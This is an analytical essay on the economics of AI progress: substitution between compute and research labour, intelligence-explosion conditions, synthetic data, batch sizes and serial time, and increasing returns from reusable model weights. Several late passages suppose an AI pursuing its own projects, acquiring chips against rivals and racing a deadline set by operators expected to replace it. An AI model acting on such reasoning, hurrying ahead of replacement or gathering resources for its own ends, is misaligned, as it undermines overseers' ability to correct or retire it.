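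The data are weak in both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would stay the same, because only the constant in the equation would change, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimates from both versions could be wrong. The frontier version is more vulnerable to this problem, because a fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments the same every year, so one of its two inputs never varies. Its close fit ($R^2$ = 0.98) is weak evidence in its favour, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

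Later figures cast doubt on the ratio of experimental compute to final training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If all the rest counts as experimental, the ratio is nine to one rather than one to three. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

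The estimate for raw compute also depends on the data used and on how compute is priced. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, on data from 2020 onwards. With a different way of pricing compute it is 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. The frontier estimates range from −0.77 to 0.13, so all are near zero or below. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

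The two inputs have also become harder to tell apart. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's chips now do some of the work that $H$ is supposed to measure.

### What σ means for AI that improves AI

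Whitfill and Wu wanted σ because it affects whether AI could set off a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with physical compute and human labour held fixed. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

$A$ is the quality of algorithms, $F$ is the CES function of experimental compute $K$ and cognitive labour $L$, γ is the weight on compute, λ is the parallelization penalty and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Once AI can do researchers' work, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ grows with $A$ while $K$ stays fixed. The table gives the condition for explosive growth in each case and applies it to one set of illustrative values.

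| | Condition | φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8, γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosive |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.67, not explosive |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, not explosive |

If σ is below one, the CES ceiling limits how much additional AI researchers can contribute, and growth could keep accelerating only if φ were above one. But if φ were above one, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

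All of this assumes that better algorithms don't make experiments cheaper. Tom Davidson, in his note for Forethought, argues that they do: if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow with $A$, and since $F$ has constant returns to scale,

$$F(AK, AL) = A\,F(K, L).$$

The condition for acceleration becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the elasticity of substitution σ. Even strict complements don't prevent acceleration, because neither input falls behind the other. The inputs expand in balance, as they would if the developer bought more of both, but here software supplies the increase.

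Better algorithms can make up for limited compute only if they improve efficiency as fast for experiments as for running AI researchers. Even then, they don't increase the number of frontier experiments, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, they enlarge the frontier model and the experimental budget in the same proportion. A developer would benefit only if it stopped raising the capability of its test models.

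### The dispute over the ceiling

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had argued that complementarity could stop such an explosion early. Its researchers cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 between capital and labour in American manufacturing, and concluded that the acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

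Davidson calculates that if compute and labour start with equal weight, a σ of 0.7 caps the pace of software progress at about six times today's, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are. The economic estimates he had heard of run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which under the same assumption puts the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He illustrates a cap of about 30 times, which requires a σ of 0.83.

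Davidson doubts that these estimates apply. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, far less than it would in an intelligence explosion. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. AI research also has some ways to save resources, such as testing an idea on a smaller scale, that have no clear counterpart in a washing-machine factory.

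The implied caps also seem too low to him. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress at most tenfold, given that they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This is an intuition, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept the low cap. His most important reason, by his own rough ranking, is that there may be several routes to better AI that don't depend on compute-heavy experiments, and only one has to work.

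Davidson settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He thinks the choice of σ within that range matters little early on. But the CES function already makes progress three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83 when research labour is multiplied by 1,000 and compute is fixed. When labour is multiplied by 100,000, progress is 16 times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

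Critics of low values of σ also argue that these values don't fit the history of research spending. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the thirteen years to 2025, while research labour grew by three or four. Suppose the two inputs started with equal shares of research spending and compute then grew 10,000 times as much as labour. Compute's share should have fallen to 2 or 3% if σ were 0.7, and to about 14% if σ were 0.83. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate compute's actual share at roughly 59 to 75%.

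That is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a low σ for frontier experiments, whose number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Laboratories would have to spend ever more on compute just to keep that number steady, so one would expect compute to take a high share of their spending. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, and that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have hidden some of the slowdown.

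An explosion could also fail to happen even if fixed compute put no ceiling on research output. Ho and Whitfill point out that in the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, compute's share of about two thirds leaves labour with an exponent of one third. This smaller exponent cuts their estimates of the returns to AI-run research to a third of their original values, all below the level needed for acceleration.

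Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answer for doubling both would be a direct, if subjective, estimate of returns to scale. For now, most modellers take a value from other research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61 and notes that similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on studies of capital and labour in the wider economy.

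### Making data with compute

A developer that has run out of new text can train ensembles or repeat the text it has, which at best makes a small data set as useful as one about five to sixteen times its size. It can also use chips to make new data, either synthetic text or *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are automatically scored practice tasks, such as programming problems with tests, that a model learns from by trial and error.

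Developers already spend compute on synthetic data, which Denain and Wu list alongside experiments and unreleased models among the costs that come before a final training run. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of what laboratories spend on data of any kind. Epoch AI suggests that better data could account for most of what is counted as algorithmic progress, so this spending may matter a great deal.

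Cunningham and colleagues expect the supply of training data to differ by type. Filtering pre-training text looks like a one-time gain. Post-training data may respond better to extra spending, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments, and AI systems could help design them.

However, a model's output can't contain more information about the world than its training data, its prompts and whatever checks its answers. More compute can rearrange what the model knows into a form that is easier to learn from, but it can't supply the result of a measurement nobody has made. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and others showed that when each generation of models learns from text written by the one before, the rarer patterns disappear first and the output gradually becomes narrower and less accurate.

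A checker supplies information the model lacks about which of its answers are correct. Suppose a model's attempts at a set of mathematics problems succeed 5% of the time and a program can verify every answer. The model then needs twenty attempts, on average, to produce one correct example. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs a million, and if it never succeeds, no amount of compute will produce one. Making data this way therefore takes the least compute where the model is already fairly good.

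Imperfect checkers make this worse. Let the checker accept every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones.

| Model's success rate | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

A good checker seldom accepts wrong code or a wrong formal proof, so compute can replace much of the human-made data in these areas. A person or another model usually has to check legal advice or a research plan, so extra compute mostly produces more examples that still need judging. An AI would need instruments as well as compute to collect new data about the physical world.

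### Getting more computation from the same electricity

A given chip running at a given speed needs a fixed amount of power, so in the very short run chips and electricity are perfect complements. A newer chip can do the same computation with less electricity, so its owner is replacing some electricity with better design and manufacturing. The table shows peak arithmetic operations per joule, in trillions, calculated from Nvidia's specifications. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.

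| Chip and year of announcement | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.8 | | |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.8 | |
| B200 (2024) | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |

Four years of chip design roughly tripled peak computation per joule at the same precision. Real workloads achieve less than peak efficiency, and cooling and networking use additional power.

The rows also show a second kind of saving, which comes from storing numbers in fewer bits. Such numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less energy to move, so each halving of the bits doubles the operations per joule. The drawback is rounding error. Training changes weights by tiny amounts, and a coarse format can round such a change to zero, so developers usually keep the sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision. This saving is also close to its limit, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

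An owner with plenty of chips and little power can also run the chips more slowly. In the textbook approximation, a chip's power use rises with the cube of its speed, because a faster chip also needs a higher voltage. If $n$ chips share a power supply $P$, each can run at a speed proportional to $(P/n)^{1/3}$, and their total computation is proportional to

$$n\left(\frac{P}{n}\right)^{1/3} = n^{2/3}P^{1/3}.$$

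Computation is approximately a Cobb-Douglas function of chips and power, with constant returns to scale and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Doubling the number of chips on the same power supply, and running each one more slowly, gives about 1.6 times the computation. This holds only over a limited range, because chips have a minimum working voltage and leak some current even when idle. Below some speed, slowing them further saves no energy per operation, and energy is again a hard limit until better chips are available.

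### Why substitution gets easier with time

In each of these pairs, it is harder to substitute one input for the other within a week than over five years. The general result is called Le Chatelier's principle, which Paul Samuelson adapted from chemistry to economics in the 1940s. Under this principle, a firm responds at least as strongly to a small change in an input's price when it has time to adjust its other inputs as when it doesn't.

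The proof compares the firm's short-run and long-run costs. At the original price, the two are equal because the firm has already arranged everything as cheaply as possible. At any other price, long-run cost can't be higher, because the firm can still choose whatever it would have chosen in the short run. Plotted against the input's price, the two curves therefore touch at the original price and the long-run curve lies below on both sides, so it bends downward more sharply. The slope of each curve is the quantity of the input that the firm uses, so the sharper bend means that this quantity responds more to a price change in the long run.

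Large changes in research methods can work in a similar way. Suppose a research method can be designed around any amount $k$ of compute per researcher, and each researcher makes $\sqrt{k}$ units of progress. A laboratory with one researcher and one unit of compute makes one unit of progress. If 99 more researchers arrive and the method still requires a full unit each, they have no compute to work with and σ looks like zero. Once the laboratory switches to a method that uses a hundredth of a unit each, every researcher makes a tenth of a unit of progress and all hundred make ten units, as they would if σ were 1.

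Davidson cites a hypothesis of this kind from the economist Charles Jones to explain why long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones. He adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks where people would take years. But finding a method that works with a hundredth of the compute may require experiments that use the same fixed supply of compute. Le Chatelier's principle implies that more freedom to adjust never makes the response smaller, but it doesn't imply that σ will reach one.

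The table collects the estimates, including those for parameters and data from the scaling laws.

| Pair | Estimate of σ | Design | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute and research labour | 2.58; between 0.89 and 2.77 in other versions | Whitfill and Wu: regression on 27 laboratory-years | Low: partly guessed data, unstable result |
| Frontier experiments and research labour | −0.10, in effect zero | The same regression with training compute added | Low: assumes a constant number of experiments |
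| Experimental compute and AI research labour | 0.83 to 1 | Davidson's judgement | An informed guess |
| Capital and labour in manufacturing | 0.7 | Study of American factories, cited by Epoch AI | Doubtful as a guide to AI research |
| Parameters and training data | About 0.6 to 0.78 | Formulas fitted to hundreds of training runs | Good for the sign, fair for the size |
| Compute and newly made data | None | No public spending figures | Unknown; depends on how well answers can be checked |
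| Chips and electricity | 0 at a fixed speed, 1 when speed can vary | Textbook approximation of power use | Sound over a limited range of speeds |

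## Time that money cannot shorten

Two laboratories working on the same project for one year will usually achieve less than one laboratory working on it for two years, even though both arrangements use two laboratory-years. The single laboratory can spend its second year following up what it learned in the first.

### The extra cost of hurrying

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call this problem *time compression diseconomies*. A company can double its research spending immediately, but its know-how builds up only as the spending continues. They describe the problem as diminishing returns with time as the fixed input. MBA students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one, even with twice as much of everything except time. Crash research programmes tend to achieve less than programmes that spend the same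 money over a longer period.

For a numerical example, suppose a laboratory's know-how grows each year by the square root of that year's spending. Spending one unit a year for two years adds two units of know-how, but spending both units in one year adds only 1.41. To gain two units in one year, the laboratory has to spend four, twice the original total. In general, building a stock $K$ in $T$ years costs

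$$T\left(\frac{K}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{K^2}{T},$$

so halving the time doubles the cost. This is the parallelization penalty with λ at 0.5, and it comes on top of any premium that suppliers charge for fast delivery.

A buyer can skip the wait if someone else has already built the stock and will sell it. Dierickx and Cool apply their argument to assets that nobody can buy, such as customers' trust or a reputation for quality.

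### Amdahl's law

In the square-root example, enough money can shorten the work to any length. Other work has an absolute minimum, because it contains steps that must follow one another. The time these steps take is *serial time*. Amdahl's law gives the effect of adding machines when a share $s$ of the original working time is serial and $n$ machines divide the rest:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

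If 5% of the work is serial, ten machines finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred machines 16.8 times and a thousand machines 19.6 times. The limit is 20 times, however many machines there are.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more machines often take on a larger job instead. Suppose a hundred machines finish a job in an hour, including three minutes of serial work. One machine would have needed about 95 hours, so the hundred machines do about 95 times as much per hour. Serial work therefore limits how soon a given job can finish much more than how much work a larger operation can do in a year. But this holds only if larger jobs don't need more serial steps, and training larger models on more data does require more of them.

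### Steps and batches in training

A model learns in a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a *batch* of examples and calculate the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The training program then moves the weights the opposite way. Many chips can share one batch, but the next step can't begin until the weights have changed. Extra chips therefore speed up training only if larger batches let the model learn in fewer steps.

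McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far this goes. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise shrinks as the batch grows. For batch size $B$ and an update of size $\epsilon$, the expected loss after one step is approximately

$$L - \epsilon g^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(a + \frac{b}{B}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the length of the true gradient, $a$ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and $b$ measures the noise. The best update size is $g^2/(a + b/B)$, and it reduces the loss by

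$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{b}{a}.$$

Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step while the batch is much smaller than $B_{\text{noise}}$, but adds almost nothing once the batch is much larger.

If $B_{\text{noise}}$ stays constant, the number of steps $S$ needed to reach a given loss is

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{noise}}}{B}\right),$$

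where $S_{\min}$ is the number needed with unlimited batches. The number of examples processed, $E$, is the batch size times the number of steps:

$$E = BS = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{noise}}}\right), \qquad E_{\min} = B_{\text{noise}}S_{\min}.$$

The two fractions in brackets multiply to one, so

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1.$$

The *critical batch size* is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, which in this simple case equals $B_{\text{noise}}$.

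| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples processed, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Compute grows in proportion to the number of examples processed. A developer who moves from the critical batch size to ten times that size needs ten times as many chips to keep each step the same length. The run then uses 5.5 times as much compute and takes 55% as long. A further tenfold increase in batch size and chips cuts that time by only 8%.

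The trade-off can also be written as

$$\frac{S_{\min}}{S} + \frac{E_{\min}}{E} = 1,$$

which is a CES function with ρ = −1. The elasticity of substitution between serial steps and examples is therefore 0.5. They are complements, and once a deadline fixes the number of steps, processing more examples can improve the model only up to a ceiling.

The derivation covers only a single update and assumes a well-chosen update size, but it described most of McCandlish and colleagues' experiments on image recognition, language modelling and video games well. The noise predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where that size ranged from about 20 examples to millions. The critical size also grew during training, typically by a factor of ten or more, because it takes more examples to find how to improve a model that is already good.

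*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training. Developers can exploit this growth by starting with small batches and enlarging them as training proceeds. The researchers did this with a billion-parameter model and reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

### Why larger models need more serial steps

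The critical batch size grows with the training data, but more slowly than the data do. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and others fitted in 2024, in which the critical size in tokens is

$$B^* = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$$

for a run of $D$ tokens. The number of steps at that size, $D/B^*$, grows as $D^{0.53}$, so ten times the data takes about 3.4 times as many steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the relationship between batch size and steps depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model.

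Larger models also add serial work because they usually have more layers, and each batch must pass through the layers one after another. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. The balanced way to use a hundred times the compute is to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. That run would therefore need about six times as many operations in sequence. If each operation takes as long as before, the run lasts longer however many chips the developer adds.

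Training methods can change this limit. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. After tuning, the best loss varied by at most about 0.004 across these batch sizes. The 2024 formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for this amount of data, so the new method may tolerate larger batches. However, part of the difference could come from how much extra loss each research group accepts.

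### How fast a step can be

A developer with a fixed deadline can fit in more training steps only by making each step faster. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the limit by assuming that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the delay in sending results between chips. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs two such multiplications per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months then leave time for about 2.2 billion steps. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible training run uses about $2\times10^{31}$ operations.

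This limit rises with the square of the time available. Twice the time allows twice the data and therefore twice the parameters, and training with both takes four times the compute.

At about $2\times10^{28}$ operations, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. More chips and cables still help at that stage, though each adds less than before. At a much larger scale, the delay in each operation limits the speed, and more chips don't help at all.

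Both limits are far off. The larger one is about 100,000 times the largest training run at the time of the study, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even a run of $10^{30}$ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. The estimates come from a theoretical model and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. If batches could grow as fast as one set of experiments suggests, chips would stay efficient up to about $3\times10^{33}$ operations. So money may limit the largest runs before serial time does.

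### Why training runs don't last for years

Training times for the largest language models have also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. A longer run adds compute without adding chips, but starting earlier means forgoing later improvements in hardware and algorithms.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and the run has to keep the hardware and algorithms it started with. According to Epoch AI, algorithms improve about threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so together they improve by a factor of about 4.05. A run that starts $T$ years before the deadline provides effective compute proportional to

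$$T \times 4.05^{-T},$$

which is greatest at $T = 1/\ln 4.05$, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a two-year run would do better to wait and use the improved technology for the last 8.6 months.

Epoch AI puts the limit on training time between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Training runs will likely reach it around May 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute may grow more slowly after that unless developers add chips faster.

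Faster progress shortens the longest worthwhile run. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the limit would fall to about 4.6 months. An AI that speeds up its own development would therefore have less reason to start long runs and more reason to use many chips at once, which brings back the problem of batch size.

### Waiting for the physical world

Outside computing, extra resources hardly speed up some processes. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and many human cell lines divide about once a day. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, or about ten hours for the bacterium and a month for the human cells. Starting with a thousand cells saves ten doublings, which cuts the month to 20 days but doesn't make any cell divide faster.

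In the decade to 2020, a drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first trial in people to approval, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association. Paying more hospitals to take part can shorten the search for patients, but it can't shorten the follow-up, so a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years.

Factories and power supplies have long delays too. John VerWey, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to production. The average was about 580 days in Japan and about 740 in the United States, so engineering alone probably doesn't determine the time. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in the United States in 2023 typically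 took about five years from the request for a grid connection to the start of operation, up from less than two years for plants completed in 2008. The physical limits on building a plant didn't change in those fifteen years, so much of the extra delay must come from queues, permits and shortages of grid capacity.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that delays like these would limit even AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates and running in millions of copies. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a large project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

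Amodei still expects very fast progress. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, because many of the most important discoveries don't depend on one another and researchers could pursue them in parallel. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, an acceleration of 100 to 200 times, but he very much doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, an acceleration of only 100 times. He finds the first more plausible because five to ten years leave time for several rounds of slow experiments.

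### What can shorten the wait

To see how much time different remedies could save, suppose a project needs 12 rounds of work, each with one month of thinking followed by four months of experiment. Suppose also that simulations take almost no time.

| Change | Total duration in months |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Thinking is 100 times as fast | 48.1 |
| Simulation replaces half of the experiments | 36 |
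| Half as many rounds | 30 |
| All three | 12.1 |

*Faster thinking* shortens only the time between experiments. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, suggests that developers could run fewer but faster copies of an AI researcher, for example at about 100 times human speed instead of five. In the invented project, thinking five times as fast saves nearly ten months, and increasing that to 100 times saves only about two more. Faster thinking would matter more in mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check a result in seconds.

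*Parallel trials* reduce the number of rounds but need more experiments. Suppose a project has to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the right experiment for each question depends on the answers to all the earlier ones. A laboratory can settle two questions in one round by running three experiments: one for the first question, and one for the second question under each possible answer to the first.

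| Questions settled per round | Rounds | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the number of rounds requires only 50% more experiments, but doing everything in one round requires about a hundred times as many. The method also requires someone to foresee every question. If a result suggests a new question, the laboratory needs another round.

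*Better-chosen experiments* can reduce the number of rounds without this drawback, though by how much is disputed. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay objected that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stop near the level of the best humans. More capable systems might need fewer attempts. Amodei answers that some facts can't be deduced from existing knowledge, so some attempts will always be necessary.

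Choosing better drugs would also shorten trials. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible, which suggests some of the remaining delay was regulatory.

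*Simulation* can replace an experiment if it predicts the result accurately. Researchers first have to check it against real measurements, which may require new experiments. Simulation helps little with chaotic systems, where tiny errors in the starting data soon spoil the prediction.

An AI may also be able to avoid the slow step. Dierickx and Cool describe how Canon competed with Xerox, whose advantage in copiers rested partly on a large repair network. Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, so it didn't have to spend years building its own network. In biology, a reliable test on cells could similarly replace a long experiment on animals. But developing the test also takes time, so it mainly helps later projects.

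### When the wait matters

Serial time matters little to an AI with no reason to hurry. It could train its models with small batches, run its experiments one after another and finish with less total compute than an AI in a rush. It would also need fewer chips at any one time.

A deadline changes this. If the project in the first table has to finish within ten months, the three changes together aren't enough, and extra laboratories help only if they reduce the number of rounds further. The deadline can also come from outside the task, as when an AI expects its operators to replace it in six months.

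An AI that values a result 5% less for each year of delay should pay at most about 5% of the result's value to get it a year sooner. For such an AI, increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size would rarely be worthwhile unless compute was a very small part of the cost.

Even short delays can be damaging when there are rivals. Dierickx and Cool argue that time compression protects whoever started first, because a latecomer has to pay more to build the same stock in less time. In the square-root example, a latecomer who wants to build in two years what the leader built in four has to spend twice as much. The leader's advantage shrinks if its know-how soon goes out of date, or if the latecomer can find a substitute, as Canon did.

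An AI's demand for chips depends on how close its work already is to the minimum time. An AI training at the critical batch size could nearly halve the length of the run by using ten times as many chips, so a rival or a deadline would give it a strong reason to acquire them. At a hundred times the critical batch size, more chips could shorten the run by at most about 1%, so their best use would be a second project.

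## Designs used many times, fixed costs and learning by doing

A laboratory that starts a second project can reuse every design, program and trained model from the first one at almost no cost. Economists usually explain increasing returns to scale in this way. By the replication argument, doubling the rival inputs $X$ doubles output $Y$ even if knowledge $A$ stays the same, so any gain in knowledge comes on top. Following Romer, Charles Jones writes this, for any factor $t$ above one, as

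$$F(tA, tX) > tY.$$

The inequality requires only that more knowledge is useful.

### What it means to double knowledge

In Jones's simplest model, labour $L$ is the only rival input in production:

$$Y = A^{\nu}L.$$

If ν is 0.5, doubling the workers doubles output, and doubling both workers and knowledge multiplies output by 2.83. The exact figure means little, because knowledge has no natural unit. If we measured knowledge by the square root of $A$ instead, doubling both inputs would quadruple output, even though production had not changed.

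An operation that doubles its chips also can't simply buy twice the knowledge, because somebody has to do the research. In the model Jones (1998) presents in *Growth*, a constant share of a growing population does it. An economy that always has twice as many people as another eventually has $2^{\nu/(1-\phi)}$ times the output per person, where φ again describes how past discoveries affect further research. If ν is 0.5 and φ is −1, so that discoveries make later ones considerably harder, output per person is 19% higher and total output is 2.4 times as large. Returns to people alone are therefore increasing, but only once the larger research staff has had time to add to knowledge.

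Human skill is not a source of increasing returns, because every worker has to learn it separately. Twice as many workers, each with twice the skill and twice the equipment, would produce four times as much, but total skill and equipment would also be four times as large. Returns can look increasing when inputs are counted per worker, so Jones's rule is to count only total quantities. An AI model's skill is in its weights, which every copy shares. Training improves all the copies at once, so an AI workforce does get these increasing returns.

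### What economists think of the argument

In late 2018, around the time of Romer's Nobel prize, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of American economists whether the nonrivalry of ideas makes increasing returns "an essential feature of technological change in a market economy". The median answer was "agree", with a confidence of 6 out of 10, according to the center's voting records. At least one member disagreed with the same confidence.

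Several panellists gave reasons for doubt. Daron Acemoglu accepted that fixed costs and market power are normal in technology, but pointed out that companies also duplicate one another's work and take one another's ideas and customers. David Autor wrote that ideas are rival in a market economy with patents. Carl Shapiro thought the key point was that developing an idea is a fixed cost, which would lead to increasing returns even if ideas did not transfer.

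The Kent Clark Center's European panel considered the same statement. Karl Whelan agreed that nonrivalry matters for growth, but not that it must produce increasing returns across a whole economy. Per Krusell added that increasing returns require the other inputs to have at least constant returns. That condition is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary. For example, if output is $A^{0.5}X^{0.9}$, the rival inputs $X$ have decreasing returns on their own, but doubling both $A$ and $X$ multiplies output by about 2.64.

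Most of these objections concern an economy of many firms and are weaker for a single operation that uses its own designs. For example, a patent stops competitors from using a design, but its owner can still use it in a hundred factories. But Acemoglu's point about duplication also applies to a single operation if its AI researchers are identical and tend to have the same ideas.

### Spreading a fixed cost

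Jones gives as examples a novel, a computer game and the redesigned Volkswagen Beetle. The first unit of each takes a great deal of work, but producing further units plausibly has constant returns. Suppose an AI model costs \$100 million to train and \$2 per million tokens to run.

| Tokens processed | Average cost per million tokens | Extra output from 1% more spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | \$102 | 51% |
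| 10 trillion | \$12 | 6% |
| 100 trillion | \$3 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 trillion | \$2.10 | 1.05% |
| 10,000 trillion | \$2.01 | 1.005% |

Average cost falls towards the running cost of \$2 but cannot go below it. Increasing returns are very large while training makes up most of the total cost, and they have almost disappeared by 1,000 trillion tokens. Beyond that, an operator ten times as large has almost no cost advantage from using the same model.

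The fixed cost may be much larger than the cost of the final training run, because it also includes failed experiments and unreleased models. If it were \$1 billion, the average cost at 1,000 trillion tokens would be \$3. The fixed cost also recurs with each new model. A developer that replaces a model after six months can spread the cost of training it over only six months of use.

Shapiro is right that a fixed cost is enough for increasing returns, but nonrivalry affects how far they extend. A factory building is also a fixed cost, but once it is full, its owner needs another one to produce more. Model weights can be copied to any number of chips, so the operator can keep spreading the same training cost over more output for as long as it can find chips and useful work.

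If competition pushes the price down to \$2, the developer covers its running costs but never recovers the \$100 million fixed cost. More generally, Jones points out that paying every rival input its marginal product uses up all the output, leaving nothing to pay for ideas. Developers therefore need some market power, a subsidy or another source of income. An AI that ran the model for its own purposes wouldn't need to recover the cost from customers, but the work would still have to be worth the cost.

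### Train once, deploy many

In the example, the model stays the same however much work it does. But an operator with more work has a reason to spend more on training, because a more efficient model needs fewer chips every time it runs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu analysed this in *Train once, deploy many* (Epoch AI, 2025). Their analysis makes two assumptions. Let $f(T, I)$ be the output from training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$.

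The output of a given model is proportional to inference compute, since twice as many copies do twice as much work:

$$f(T, I) = g(T)\,I.$$

An operator can also exchange one kind of compute for the other without changing output. Using a factor $x$ less training compute requires a factor $x^c$ more inference compute:

$$f(T, I) = f\!\left(\frac{T}{x},\; I x^{c}\right).$$

Setting $x = T$ in the second formula gives $f(1, I T^c)$, and by the first formula this equals $g(1)\,I\,T^c$. Output is therefore proportional to

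$$I\,T^{c}.$$

An operator that doubles its chips can double both $T$ and $I$, which multiplies output by $2^{1+c}$. With $c = 1$, the results are as follows.

| Training compute | Inference compute | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

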